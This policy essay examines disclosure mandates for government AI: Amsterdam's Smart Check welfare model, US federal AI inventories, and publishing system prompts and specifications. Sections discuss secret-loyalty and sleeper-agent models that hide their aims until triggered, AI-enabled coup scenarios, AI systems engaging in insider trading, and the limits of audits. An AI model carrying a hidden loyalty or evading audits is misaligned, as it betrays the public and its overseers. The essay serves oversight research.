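The argument from error detection depends on two factual claims, that agencies overlook faults in their own systems and that outsiders who get the documents find some of those faults in time to matter. If both are true, publication can protect people who never read a register. Amsterdam's Smart Check, a model for screening welfare applications, is a good test of these claims because the city examined the model and also gave reporters access to it. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, studied it with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

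Amsterdam started designing Smart Check in 2019. At the time, a caseworker read each welfare application and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. The model would take over the caseworker's screening, and the city hoped to conduct fewer investigations and find errors in a larger share of them. *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an MIT Technology Review story carried by the Pulitzer Center, reports that the city projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

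Smart Check scored each application on 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses on file. Scores above 0.56 led to further investigation. The designers chose a type of model whose predictions are relatively easy to explain. They left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided inputs such as postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity.

The model was trained on 3,400 past investigations, which caused two problems. Any prejudice in those investigations could pass into the model. Investigators had also labelled more than half of the training cases as worth investigating, while in ordinary work the city flagged only about 7% of people on welfare.

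In May 2022, the city's analysts ran Smart Check on recent applications. Investigators then rechecked the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. Smart Check wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch citizenship about 30% more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women. The caseworkers were biased in the other direction and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

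These figures use the city's definition of fairness, which compares the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flags. The city chose this definition because it spreads the burden of needless investigations evenly. The figures from Lighthouse Reports show that other definitions gave different results for the same model.

| What the measure counts (original model) | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
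| All flags, as a share of the group | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of the group (the city's measure) | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of people who did not need investigating | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures, but on the last, a flag was more likely to be wrong if the applicant was Dutch. If two groups differ in the share of applications that need investigating, a model that makes wrong flags cannot equalise all four measures at once. An agency that published only the last measure could make this model look biased against Dutch applicants.

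To correct the bias, the data scientists changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had deserved investigation, they gave less weight to those of people with non-Western nationalities and more to those of people with Western ones. Among cases that had not deserved it, they did the opposite. The model then wrongly flagged the two groups at nearly the same rate, and in internal tests it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers at selecting applications for extra scrutiny.

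The city then tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 live applications in 2023, and the bias returned in the opposite direction. Smart Check now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also led to more investigations than before and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications with errors. Lighthouse Reports suggested that the threshold was too low, which the city could have fixed easily, but found the reversed bias harder to explain.

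The project team wanted about 12 more months to work on the model, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. He later told the council that he would have found it very difficult to justify a model with "enormous bias", and that other parties would rightly have criticised him. The city estimates that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

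### Whether openness caught the fault

Amsterdam opened far more of its system than any rule in the previous section requires. When Lighthouse Reports asked for records in January 2023, the city immediately handed over code, documentation and versions of the model. Data protection law prevented it from sharing applicants' records, so the reporters wrote tests that officials ran on the real data. The city then sent back totals for groups such as women, parents and people under 30. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes this as a first, as far as the newsroom knows. One weakness of the method is that reporters have to trust the totals. Officials also could not fully reproduce some of the city's earlier results.

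The city's own testing caught the main faults. Its analysts found the bias against migrants eight months before the reporters asked for anything. The city then found the reversed bias while monitoring the pilot, and Groot Wassink ended the project a year and a half before the investigation came out in June 2025. The reporters confirmed these findings independently, which is valuable because an agency's account of its own tests may be wrong.

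Outsiders also found that Smart Check was more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children, and that correcting its bias by nationality had widened this gap. The city had missed this because, as a spokesperson confirmed, its bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children.

Other outsiders had raised objections well before the pilot. The Participation Council, a committee of welfare recipients and their advocates, saw the plan in autumn 2021 and persuaded the city to drop age and some other inputs. In March 2022, it asked the city to end the project, arguing that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights campaigner who advised the city informally, warned that reweighting by nationality could leave bias against smaller groups, such as migrant women. The city had consulted both directly, so neither relied on a public document.

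Rotterdam provides better evidence for the error-detection argument, because the city told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare-fraud model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. Lighthouse Reports' 2023 investigation found bias against women, parents and people who were not native Dutch speakers. Outsiders found what the city had missed, but they needed unusual access. Lighthouse Reports spent two years seeking the code, the model and the training data. According to Global Voices' *Undertones* (2023), Rotterdam agreed to share only the skeleton of the algorithm and released the training data by accident. No publication mandate would require a city to release welfare recipients' data.

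A register entry would have been much less useful to the reporters in either city, as Amsterdam's shows. The city submitted Smart Check to the Dutch Algorithm Register in spring 2023, when the tool's test results looked good. The Municipality of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness* entry, last edited in September 2025, correctly marks the tool as out of use, but still presents the model as fairer than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and better than staff at choosing cases. It omits the pilot's results, which contradicted both claims, so someone who relied on the register would conclude that the city had abandoned a successful tool. The entry also dates the pilot from April to July 2023, while Lighthouse Reports dates it from June to August.

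### What the Homeland Security inventory revealed

American reporters have had less to work with, because federal inventories describe AI uses but don't include code or models to test. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) posted its latest inventory in January 2026. It listed more than 200 active uses, and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had added 25 since the previous summer, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026).

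One of the additions was Mobile Fortify, a phone app that compares a person's face or fingerprints with government records. Agents had used it since May 2025. DHS classed the app as high-impact, but ICE had not finished the impact assessment or the procedures for monitoring harm, and it had no appeal process for people contesting a result. Eight months after deployment, DHS listed ICE's pre-deployment testing as "in-progress". This did not yet break the White House rules, which gave agencies until April 2026 to comply, but readers could see that ICE had started using the app before completing the checks.

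The public learned of the app from leaked emails reported by the news site 404 Media in June 2025, not from the inventory. That November, EPIC's *Coalition Letter on ICE Mobile Fortify FRT* (2025), from a privacy campaign group and its allies, objected to the lack of a dedicated privacy assessment. Illinois and Chicago sued over the app and other surveillance on 12 January 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit casts new light on ICE, CBP’s expanding biometric, visual surveillance dragnet*. 404 Media also documented the most troubling error, in which the app misidentified a woman twice during a raid, as Tech Policy Press' *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* notes. The inventory added official confirmation that NEC supplied the app, according to Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC*. It also gave critics the department's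 admission that safeguards were unfinished.

Reporters learned from DHS's inventory that ICE used a Palantir tool with commercially available language models to process tips from the public. Palantir, a data-analysis company, had not appeared in the department's earlier inventories. According to DHS's *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing*, the model adds a short summary to each tip, which analysts see before they read the details. The tool also helps them identify urgent cases. DHS listed it as not high-impact. Knowing this, an outsider can ask how often the summaries are wrong and whether a misleading one could send officers to someone's door, but answering those questions requires test results.

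Because DHS had published its inventory and its reasoning, outsiders could also dispute its classifications. DHS accepted 51 active uses as high-impact but decided that another 46, which the rules presumed to be high-impact, were not. One of the 46 was ELITE, a Palantir tool that extracts information from records such as warrants to help officers find leads. DHS reasoned that the tool only produced standardised address data, which was not the principal basis for any decision. Varoon Mathur, a former AI adviser at the White House budget office, called the classifications "jarring".

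Publicity has not obviously restrained ICE. In June 2026, Cox reported in *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces to Verify* that ICE planned to offer potentially more than a thousand other agencies a face-recognition app for checking immigration status.

### Whether publication makes agencies more careful

Publication could also prevent errors before any outsider reads the documentation. Officials who expect criticism have a reason to test a system before publishing and to abandon it if they cannot defend it. This works only if officials expect people to read the document, care how those readers react, and respond by improving the system rather than its description.

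No study seems to have compared how much agencies tested their systems before and after they had to publish, and the cases above give only hints about whether publishing made a difference. Groot Wassink's remark about justified criticism suggests that fear of exposure helped to end Smart Check, but he was talking about rival parties on the council, who would have questioned him with or without a register entry. The city had also done its first bias tests a year before it registered the model. A national scandal had given it a more obvious motive. The government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of an algorithm, and the cabinet had resigned over it in 2021.

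Careful agencies may also be more willing to publish. Lighthouse Reports concluded that Amsterdam was so forthcoming because it had worked hard on fairness and was confident in the result. If that is common, open agencies will have better-tested systems even where openness has no effect on testing.

Knowing that a system will have to be listed does not always make an agency test it first. Federal agencies have had to inventory their AI since 2020, so ICE could expect to list its Mobile Fortify app, yet it deployed the app before completing the tests. Agencies can also respond by lowering a system's classification. New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* found that DHS first classed 33% of its AI uses in 2024 as affecting safety or rights, then downgraded several immigration tools and ended at 20%. DHS has to list a tool either way, so the incentive to downgrade it probably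 comes from the extra duties attached to the category.

Writing the documents may still improve a system, as the British advice on keeping unpublished records assumes. But an agency could get that benefit from a private document. Publication would add to it only if officials took more care over a text that outsiders would read. That is plausible, and a known audience may have had some influence in the Amsterdam case, but it has not been proven that mandates have this effect.

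### Effects on trust

Governments often justify publication by saying it builds public trust. This assumes that people will learn about the documents, understand them and find them reassuring, and that more trust is good.

Experiments suggest that the kind of information provided affects public trust. Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen, in *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (2023), gave people two scenarios, a refused visa and a suspicion of welfare fraud. Explaining how the algorithm had reached its result raised trust more than making the algorithm available for inspection, though the effects differed between the scenarios. A register is closer to making a system available than to explaining a decision, so these results give little reason to expect a register to raise trust much.

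More detail can also reduce trust. René Kizilcec's *How Much Information?* (2016) studied 103 students on an online course where an algorithm adjusted the marks students gave each other. Students who got a lower mark than they expected trusted the system less, unless they received an explanation of how it worked. Adding the raw marks and the details of the calculation lowered their trust again. The sample was small, and a course mark matters less than a benefit payment, so the result may not carry over to government.

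In Amsterdam, three meetings with city staff failed to win over the Participation Council. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, said that the group had distrusted the Smart Check model "from the start". The pilot later showed that more trust would have been a mistake, and publishing its results honestly would have lowered trust in the model. Many claimants would also trust the invented fraud-risk model less if the agency published that 86% of the claims it flags are honest, and they would be right to ask what happens to people after a flag. An agency that treats trust as the aim therefore has a reason to leave the figure out.

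### Seeing a system without understanding or controlling it

In *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford challenge the idea that disclosure leads to accountability. They argue that people can look inside a system without learning how it behaves, especially when it depends on changing data and on the staff who use it. Disclosure may also achieve nothing if the people who see a harm cannot stop it. An organisation can also hide important facts by releasing so much material that nobody finds them.

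*Accountable Algorithms* (Joshua Kroll, Joanna Huey and colleagues, 2017) argues that publishing source code is often insufficient for checking an agency's conduct, and often unnecessary. Source code alone does not show which version the agency ran or what data it used. With machine learning, the code may show how the model learned but not the rule that it learned. Cryptography offers another way to check. An agency can commit to a decision rule in advance, in a form that it cannot later change without detection. It can then prove mathematically that it used this rule in a particular case, without revealing the rule. This would show a claimant that the agency had treated her by the same rule as everyone else, but someone would still have to judge whether the rule was a good one.

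In the Smart Check case, Lighthouse Reports received the code and documentation but found that it still could not verify the city's analysis without some kind of test data. It took eight months of tests, with the city's help, to get the answers.

Defenders of publication can reply that ordinary readers do not need to understand a system themselves, because journalists, auditors and courts can do it for them. Some of these readers also have the power to act on what they find. The Hague court struck down the SyRI legislation partly because the risk model was secret and the court could not assess it. In the United States, reporters reduced a long inventory to a few facts that lawmakers and campaigners could use.

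Detection by outsiders depends on someone choosing to look. Lighthouse Reports has examined welfare-fraud algorithms in five European countries, but a newsroom cannot spend months on every council's scoring tool. Reporters will also tend to choose systems that already look suspicious, so they may miss serious faults in systems that look ordinary. An auditor with a legal right to the full records could select systems at random and would not need the agency's goodwill.

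The timing of disclosure also matters. Elisabeth IJmker, an Amsterdam councillor, learned about Smart Check in March 2023, the month officials had planned to start the pilot. The city had been working on the model for years by then, and she felt it was informing the council rather than asking for a vote.

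## Publishing the rules of behaviour given to a government's AI

A system can harm people by doing exactly what its operator asked. If a benefits agency told its chatbot never to mention the right of appeal, reporters who checked its answers for errors might find none. This risk is a separate argument for letting the public read the model specification and the system prompt, which determine whom a government's AI obeys and which orders it refuses.

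The argument depends on four premises:

- Governments are replacing officials who might refuse an unlawful order with systems that follow instructions.
- Whoever writes the instructions could make a system favour a party or a person.
- If the instructions are public, courts, legislators and political rivals can notice the favouritism and act on it.
- The published text is the one installed in the system, and the system follows it.

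### Officials who can refuse an order

Leaders need many people's cooperation to use public power. A minister who wanted to stop benefits in a town that had voted for the opposition would need officials to draft the rule, change the payment files and answer the complaints. Any of them could refuse, stall or call a journalist. *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, by the research group Forethought, gives the example of South Korea in 2024, when several military commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis. Forethought thinks their refusal probably prevented a greater catastrophe.

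American law relies partly on this kind of reluctance. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) explains that soldiers have a duty to disobey some unlawful orders, and that civil servants have a right to refuse them, although its extent is unclear. Officials also fear prosecution and lawsuits, which an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on a computer) does not face. In a hypothetical case from the article, a prison warden punishes a disrespectful prisoner by forging a doctor's note to stop his medicine, and losing the medicine permanently damages his eyesight. The prisoner could sue a human warden, but if an AI agent ran the prison and did the same, he might have nobody to sue, because the agent is not a legal person, the medical staff believed the note, and the state has immunity.

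This premise fits future systems better than current ones. O'Keefe and colleagues are mainly concerned with agents that match human experts at any computer task, and they wrote in 2025 that none existed yet. GOV.UK Chat answers routine questions that no official would have had a reason to refuse to answer.

But an agency doesn't need very advanced AI to remove a person who might object. If managers at the hypothetical benefits agency let the fraud score stop payments automatically, they would remove the officer who might have noticed that most of the flagged claims came from one town.

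### Loyalty in the written rules

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, distinguishes two ways AI systems in government could serve the wrong people. A system with a singular loyalty obeys one person or a small group rather than the institution as a whole. A system with a secret loyalty appears to serve the institution but works for someone else. The paper is about AI far more capable than the systems of 2025, although a simple chatbot could also have a singular loyalty.

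AI systems can become loyal to a single person without anyone plotting it. In one scenario in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a head of state insists that military robots must obey him as commander-in-chief. The armed forces are in a hurry because tensions with a rival power are rising. The developers train the robots to obey both him and the law, without clear guidance on which comes first, and the robots then carry out some of his illegal orders. A legislator who read the specification in time could have noticed that it lacked a rule for such conflicts.

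The system prompt of the invented benefits chatbot could be partisan in more ordinary ways. "Credit the minister for every increase in payments" would favour a party. "Do not mention appeals unless the claimant asks" would save money at the claimants' expense. A welfare lawyer who read the second instruction would recognise the problem immediately, but she would find it much harder to discover by talking to the chatbot, because she would have to notice what its answers left out.

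Writing a good rule is harder than spotting a bad one, because leaders have legitimate authority, so a system cannot treat every firm order as suspicious, and in a constitutional crisis different authorities may disagree about what is legal. O'Keefe and colleagues propose that governments use law-following AI, agents that serve the people they work for but refuse to break the law for them. They contrast these agents with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when breaking it would harm their principal more than it helped. Under the proposal, an agent could not take certain powerful government jobs until someone had shown that it rigorously follows the law, though it would not have to obey every law perfectly. O'Keefe and colleagues care most about constitutional law, criminal law and basic tort law, and would let an agent take some actions that might turn out to be illegal.

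A specification that only told a system to "follow the law" would leave out most of what a reader needs to know. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo et al., 2026) lists the choices this leaves open, such as which country's law applies, which areas of law count, and how the system should interpret an unclear rule. It proposes giving outside researchers who study these questions a right to read the specification and system prompt actually in use, redacted where necessary to protect a company's intellectual property.

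*AI-Enabled Coups* recommends that users always be able to read the specification of the system they are using. For high-stakes uses such as military systems, it recommends giving the full text to several independent parties (officials, a significant number of the developer's employees, expert bodies, and legislators from all major parties) and a redacted version to the public. M-26-04, by contrast, does not guarantee even the purchasing agency access to the system prompt.

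### The complaint about Grok

The federal government already has one public rule on how its language models should behave, the July 2025 executive order on truthfulness and neutrality. A complaint about Grok, made by Elon Musk's xAI, gives some idea of what outsiders can achieve with a public rule when they cannot see the model's instructions or test results.

In August 2025, more than 30 groups asked Vought to keep Grok out of federal agencies. Axios (2025) reported that most of them opposed many of President Trump's policies, but they based their case on his own order. Their letter, published by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen (2025), relied on Grok's public posts. Grok had promoted the claim of a "white genocide" in South Africa, expressed doubt about the Holocaust death toll and called itself "MechaHitler". The groups also complained that the government had published no evaluation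 of Grok and that xAI had released no safety tests.

The General Services Administration then made Grok available to every federal agency, and the coalition objected again in Public Citizen's *Urgent Follow-Up on Federal Procurement of Grok AI* (2025). The agreement runs for 18 months and costs each agency 42 cents, according to *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026). The coalition sent a third letter, Public Citizen's *Third Follow-Up on Federal Procurement of Grok AI* (2026), on 2 February. By then Grok had also produced sexualised images of children and of women who had not consented, and the budget office had still not told agencies to stop using it. The coalition asked the office to state publicly whether anyone had evaluated Grok against the order, and to require disclosure of all its safety tests.

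The coalition also cited Senate testimony by Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser. According to the third letter, he confirmed that models that produce antisemitic content or Holocaust denial violate the requirements. A statement carried by Common Dreams makes the stronger claim that he said several times that Grok itself violated the order. The letter's narrower claim is safer to rely on.

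Hickok, whose organisation signed the letters, wrote in March 2026 that Grok was still widely deployed across the government, including on GenAI.mil, a Defense Department platform with more than 3 million military and civilian users.

The coalition's evidence came from the public version of Grok, and xAI might have given agencies a version with different instructions or filters. Publishing the government version's system prompt and test results would have let the coalition check whether its examples applied to that version. But the budget office already had three letters documenting many failures and took no public action. Better documents might not have changed that, because the coalition had no power to enforce the order.

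### Where the text and the system can differ

Even a complete, well-written specification is useful to the public only if the government's system follows it, and training does not guarantee that. OpenAI's specification tells its models to comply with applicable laws, and Anthropic's constitution has included instructions against illegal activity. Yet O'Keefe and colleagues found it unclear how well either company's deployed systems follow the law, and Kolt and colleagues cite research in which AI systems engaged in insider trading.

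Vague wording makes behaviour still harder to predict. Kolt and colleagues give the example of a system told to "respect privacy" that is then asked to identify the owners of anonymous social media accounts from public information. The system could reasonably refuse, or it could decide that public information is fair to use, so someone who had read the prompt would not know which to expect.

Publishing the rules would not reveal a secret loyalty, because whoever added it would leave it out of the text. A model with a secret loyalty could behave normally until it recognised a particular person or situation. Researchers have already built demonstration models, known as "sleeper agents", that hide their aims until they can act on them.

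Secret loyalties are a smaller danger in current systems than in future ones. In April 2025, Davidson and his co-authors judged that models trained to deceive did so in basic, easily discovered ways, and that adding a secret loyalty to a prominent model took so much technical work that hiding it would have been very difficult. They expect this protection to weaken as AI takes over AI development. A chief executive could then have AI systems insert the loyalty without involving employees, and tell each generation of models to pass it on to the next. For now, a public agency has more reason to worry about a model that simply fails to follow its published rules.

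The government may also use a different model from the one the public knows. For example, Anthropic has a government version of Claude called ClaudeGov. Hickok writes that the public cannot see what "government versions" other vendors may have supplied, or the results of any tests that agencies ran on them. When she wrote, the main federal website for these tools did not list which models or versions xAI and OpenAI provided.

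Because some developers build separate versions of their models for governments, a reader cannot assume that a developer's published constitution covers those versions, or that they have the same filters and prompts as the public ones. Developers could easily remove much of this doubt by listing the models that each specification covers, including government versions, and describing any differences.

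### Checking the installed system

Independent tests are the most direct way to find out whether a system follows its rules. A tester can give the system situations in which the published text requires a refusal and count how often it refuses. Kolt and colleagues recommend repeating these tests, because a language model can respond differently to the same request. They also recommend testing agents' actions in realistic settings, in addition to their written answers, and having experts review the results.

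These tests can already find frequent failures, but they are much weaker evidence that rare failures do not occur. Suppose an auditor puts 3,000 test questions to the benefits chatbot and it never breaks a rule. At 95% confidence, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000, or about 100 failures in 100,000 conversations. This estimate assumes that the test questions resemble real ones and that the model behaves the same way when it recognises a test. A secret loyalty that depended on a code phrase would stay hidden unless the auditor happened to use it. In a later policy article, Forethought considers current methods insufficient for measuring qualities such as lawfulness and resistance to manipulation.

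An auditor looking for a secret loyalty needs to examine the model's internal workings, and *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends giving auditors access to these and to the training data. Ideally, auditors would also get the training code and a detailed history of changes to it, because inserting a loyalty might require unusual techniques that would show up there. The paper favours independent auditors. If a company refuses to give outsiders full access, the paper suggests that an internal team do the deeper audit while outsiders do a more limited one. It also calls for more research on detection, so a clean audit would not yet prove that a model had no secret loyalty.

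Checking that the installed model is the documented one is an easier technical problem. A developer can run the model's weights through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. Changing a single number in the file produces a different fingerprint. If the developer stores the fingerprint in several safe places straight after training, an auditor can later calculate the installed copy's fingerprint and compare the two.

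The calculation works today, but a fingerprint taken after someone has tampered with the training will match the tampered model. An auditor also needs access to the computer where the model runs, which may belong to the vendor. A fingerprint of the weights does not cover the system prompt or the filters, which can change the system's behaviour on their own. The agency could publish fingerprints of these too, even if it kept the texts secret. This would be a simple form of the cryptographic commitment that Kroll and Huey's group proposed for decision rules. A court that later obtained the prompt could confirm that it was the one the agency had committed to, but someone would also need to have checked that the system was using it.

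Someone also has to monitor the system after it is installed. Forethought's policy article points out that government contracts often forbid the vendor to keep any data, so the vendor cannot easily see how an agency uses the model. The article suggests that agencies keep comprehensive logs of their AI use, that these logs count as federal records, and that software automatically flag suspicious behaviour to an oversight body such as a congressional committee. The logs would provide evidence of what the system actually did, which a specification cannot provide.

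### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A legal dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon has revealed a little about the rules for one government model. In March 2026, the Department of War, as the administration calls the Defense Department, designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and barred its products from the department's contracts. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the department did this because Anthropic insisted on keeping certain contractual limits on how the government could use its models and spoke publicly about its concerns.

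The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts. In August, a federal judge in California rejected one of them as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority held that a supplier could be a risk under the second statute without any hostile intent. Anthropic has challenged that ruling.

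The government's evidence in the appeals case was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had claimed a potential military operation would violate its terms of use, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Anthropic later resolved the refusals, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. This suggests that it changed either the model or its safeguards, but the public has no specification that would show what changed.

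The government also dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate ClaudeGov after deployment. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports that the judges found it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the majority thought the way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain military operations even if the company could no longer reach the installed model.

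These facts came out through litigation, and the documentation rules would not have forced their release. The case reveals little about the terms that Anthropic's competitors accepted. Publishing a model's specification would not show every limit on its use, because a contract can forbid a use that the model would not refuse.

### Political pressure over the wording

Opponents of publication can argue that public rules attract political attacks. A rule about which orders a model will refuse is easy to quote in a speech. An administration that dislikes the rule can threaten the developer's contracts until it is changed, and the next administration can demand the opposite. If developers expect this, they may publish vague principles and put the real rules in training data or filters that nobody outside the company reads.

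The Pentagon dispute supports part of this argument. The California judge found that the government had punished Anthropic for speaking publicly. The appeals court disagreed, and attributed the designation it was reviewing to Anthropic's refusal of a specific contract term. Either way, the appeals ruling gives vendors a reason to be careful about what they write down. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government could now use the statute against other domestic suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational requirements. A published list of orders that a model will refuse could become evidence in such a case.

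Secrecy would not have protected Anthropic from this pressure, though, because the Pentagon knew about the limits from negotiating the contract. If Anthropic had said nothing in public, the department could have pressed for the same changes with fewer people watching. According to Forethought's policy article, the conflict has also drawn Congress's attention to autonomous weapons and surveillance.

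The purchasing clause for civilian agencies shows that public pressure can also improve the wording. An early draft from the General Services Administration would have required AI systems to produce outputs for "all lawful purposes", according to EPIC (2026). Read literally, this would have overridden any limit in a developer's specification stricter than the law. The agency removed the provision after public comments that included objections from EPIC and its allies. In August, EPIC and three other groups asked it to remove the "unbiased AI" requirements too, which they considered ill-defined, and the final clause dropped the neutrality wording. Industry had also objected, so the changes cannot be credited to the campaigners alone. But the campaigners could comment on the wording only because the agency had published it.

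Publication is partly meant to allow political argument over these rules, since they affect how the state treats people. The objection that it invites such argument is strongest when one side can punish the rules' author, as the Pentagon could. *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends giving the full text to legislators from all major parties. This would not stop an administration from demanding a change, but it would make the change harder to hide from the opposition.

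## What disclosure mandates have produced

The case for publishing these documents depends on agencies obeying the rules and writing something useful. Researchers have found agencies in several countries that published nothing, left questions blank, or filled every field with text that tells readers very little. The best evidence comes from the American federal inventories, because one team has linked the entries across three years.

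### Following the same tools through three inventories

*Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) compares what agencies wrote about the same AI uses in 2023, 2024 and 2025. Each year's inventory replaces the last, and readers have to work out for themselves what changed.

Linking the entries was difficult because they have no lasting identifiers. The public file for 2024 had no identifier column, 704 entries in the 2025 file lacked an identifier, and agencies often renamed their tools. The researchers compared entries only within the same agency. They first linked entries with identical titles, and those where one long title began with the other entry's full title. For the rest, a program scored every possible pair from 0 to 1, weighting the title at 72%, the description at 20% and the bureau name at 8%. An algorithm then chose the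 best set of one-to-one pairs, and the first author checked the more likely ones by hand, accepting "Taxpayer 90 (Palantir prototype)" and "Taxpayer 90" as a match but rejecting "Climate Change Assessment Tool" and "DHS Asset Assessment Tool".

The title rules matched 1,162 entries between 2024 and 2025, and manual review added 170, for a total of 1,332, or about 62% of the 2024 entries. The findings cover only the matched tools and may not hold for the rest, which agencies may have dropped, merged or renamed beyond recognition. The researchers also determined which questions agencies had to answer for each entry. They compared answers only where the rules required one in both years, because a blank is not a compliance failure when no answer is required.

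Sources disagree about the size of the 2024 inventory. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* gives 1,757 entries, which would make the 2025 total of 3,611 a 105% increase. Das and colleagues counted 2,133, which makes the increase 69%. The higher count is more reliable because it is the number of entries in the budget office's own consolidated file. It is also consistent with the increase of nearly 70% reported in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. The lower count may come from an earlier version of the file, but Government Executive does not explain its figure.

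Even the smaller rise is a poor measure of how fast AI use is growing. NASA's entries rose from 18 to 425, and a spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency had started listing research projects it had previously left out. Without NASA, the inventory grew by about 51%.

### Tools that left the top risk category

In 2024, agencies labelled their riskier tools "rights-impacting", "safety-impacting" or both. The "high-impact" category replaced these labels in 2025. Das and colleagues matched 272 tools that had carried one of the old labels. Agencies classed 228 of them as high-impact in 2025. Of the other 44 (16%), agencies classed 28 as not high-impact and put 16 in a new category for tools that the rules presume to be high-impact but that the agency has decided are not. Another 13 tools had neither label in 2024 but were classed as high-impact in 2025.

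A separate analysis in Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) matched tools by agency and name and found that agencies kept 85% of the riskier tools in the top category and downgraded 32. This is nearly the same result, so the finding does not depend on one team's matching method.

Some of these changes may have been correct. According to Brookings, the 2024 rules covered tools that "control or significantly influence" an outcome, while the 2025 rules cover only those that are a principal basis for it. Das and colleagues describe the principal-basis test as part of both years' definitions. If Brookings is right, some tools left the high-impact category because the definition narrowed. Readers could identify those tools from the agencies' reasons, but most of the 44 entries contained no reason or only a stock sentence. Agencies did not have to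 justify moving a tool straight to "not high-impact", and they gave no explanation for 18 of the 28 tools they moved this way.

Agencies had to justify the "presumed but not" label. They wrote 109 justifications for the 110 tools in that category, using only 69 different texts. The Justice Department used the same restatement of the definition for all 32 of its entries. Customs and Border Protection came closer to giving a real reason for its face-matching tool at airline check-in, saying that travellers could choose not to use it. In several entries, the Energy Department said that the tool was still in development and that nobody had yet determined its impact.

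A tool's classification determines which questions an agency must answer about it. In 2024 the Justice Department classed LexisNexis Accurint, a commercial records-search tool, as rights-impacting and left the question about an impact assessment blank. In 2025 it described the tool's outputs in identical words but moved the tool to "presumed but not" with the stock sentence, so the department no longer had to answer that question.

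The hypothetical fraud-risk model illustrates how much information can be lost this way. The 2025 inventory had nine risk-management questions for deployed high-impact tools, covering testing before deployment, the impact assessment, potential impacts, independent review, monitoring, operator training, fail-safes, appeals and public consultation. Suppose the benefits agency can answer four of them.

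| How the agency classes the fraud-risk model | Risk questions it must answer | Must it give a reason? | Missing answers a reader would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-impact | 9 | No | 5 |
| Presumed high-impact, but not | 0 | Yes | 0 |
| Not high-impact | 0 | No | 0 |

The agency could avoid all nine questions by writing that an officer makes the final decision. A count of blank answers would then show an improvement, even though the agency knew no more about its model than before.

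Agencies can also classify similar tools differently. PATTERN, which scores prisoners' risk of reoffending, appeared twice in the 2025 inventory. The Office of Justice Programs classed it as high-impact, but the Federal Bureau of Prisons did not.

### What agencies left blank

Das and colleagues found that 102 of the deployed high-impact entries in 2025, or 44.9%, gave no information about the tool's potential impacts, but the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) accounted for 94 of them. Outside the VA, only about 6% of entries lacked this information. Using a broader measure, Brookings reported that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked at least one required piece of information about managing risk.

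Many of the answers agencies did give were uninformative. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) was already using a tool to screen résumés, but wrote that it would identify potential impacts during an impact assessment. In many entries, the Justice Department answered every question about safeguards by saying that the case owner had relied on the department's governance practices. DHS was more forthcoming about a tool that assesses passengers, acknowledging that bias could single out certain kinds of traveller, but it did not say who reviews a flagged passenger or how anyone would notice a missed threat. Agencies reported established operator training for only 18.1% of the high-impact tools for which they had to answer that question.

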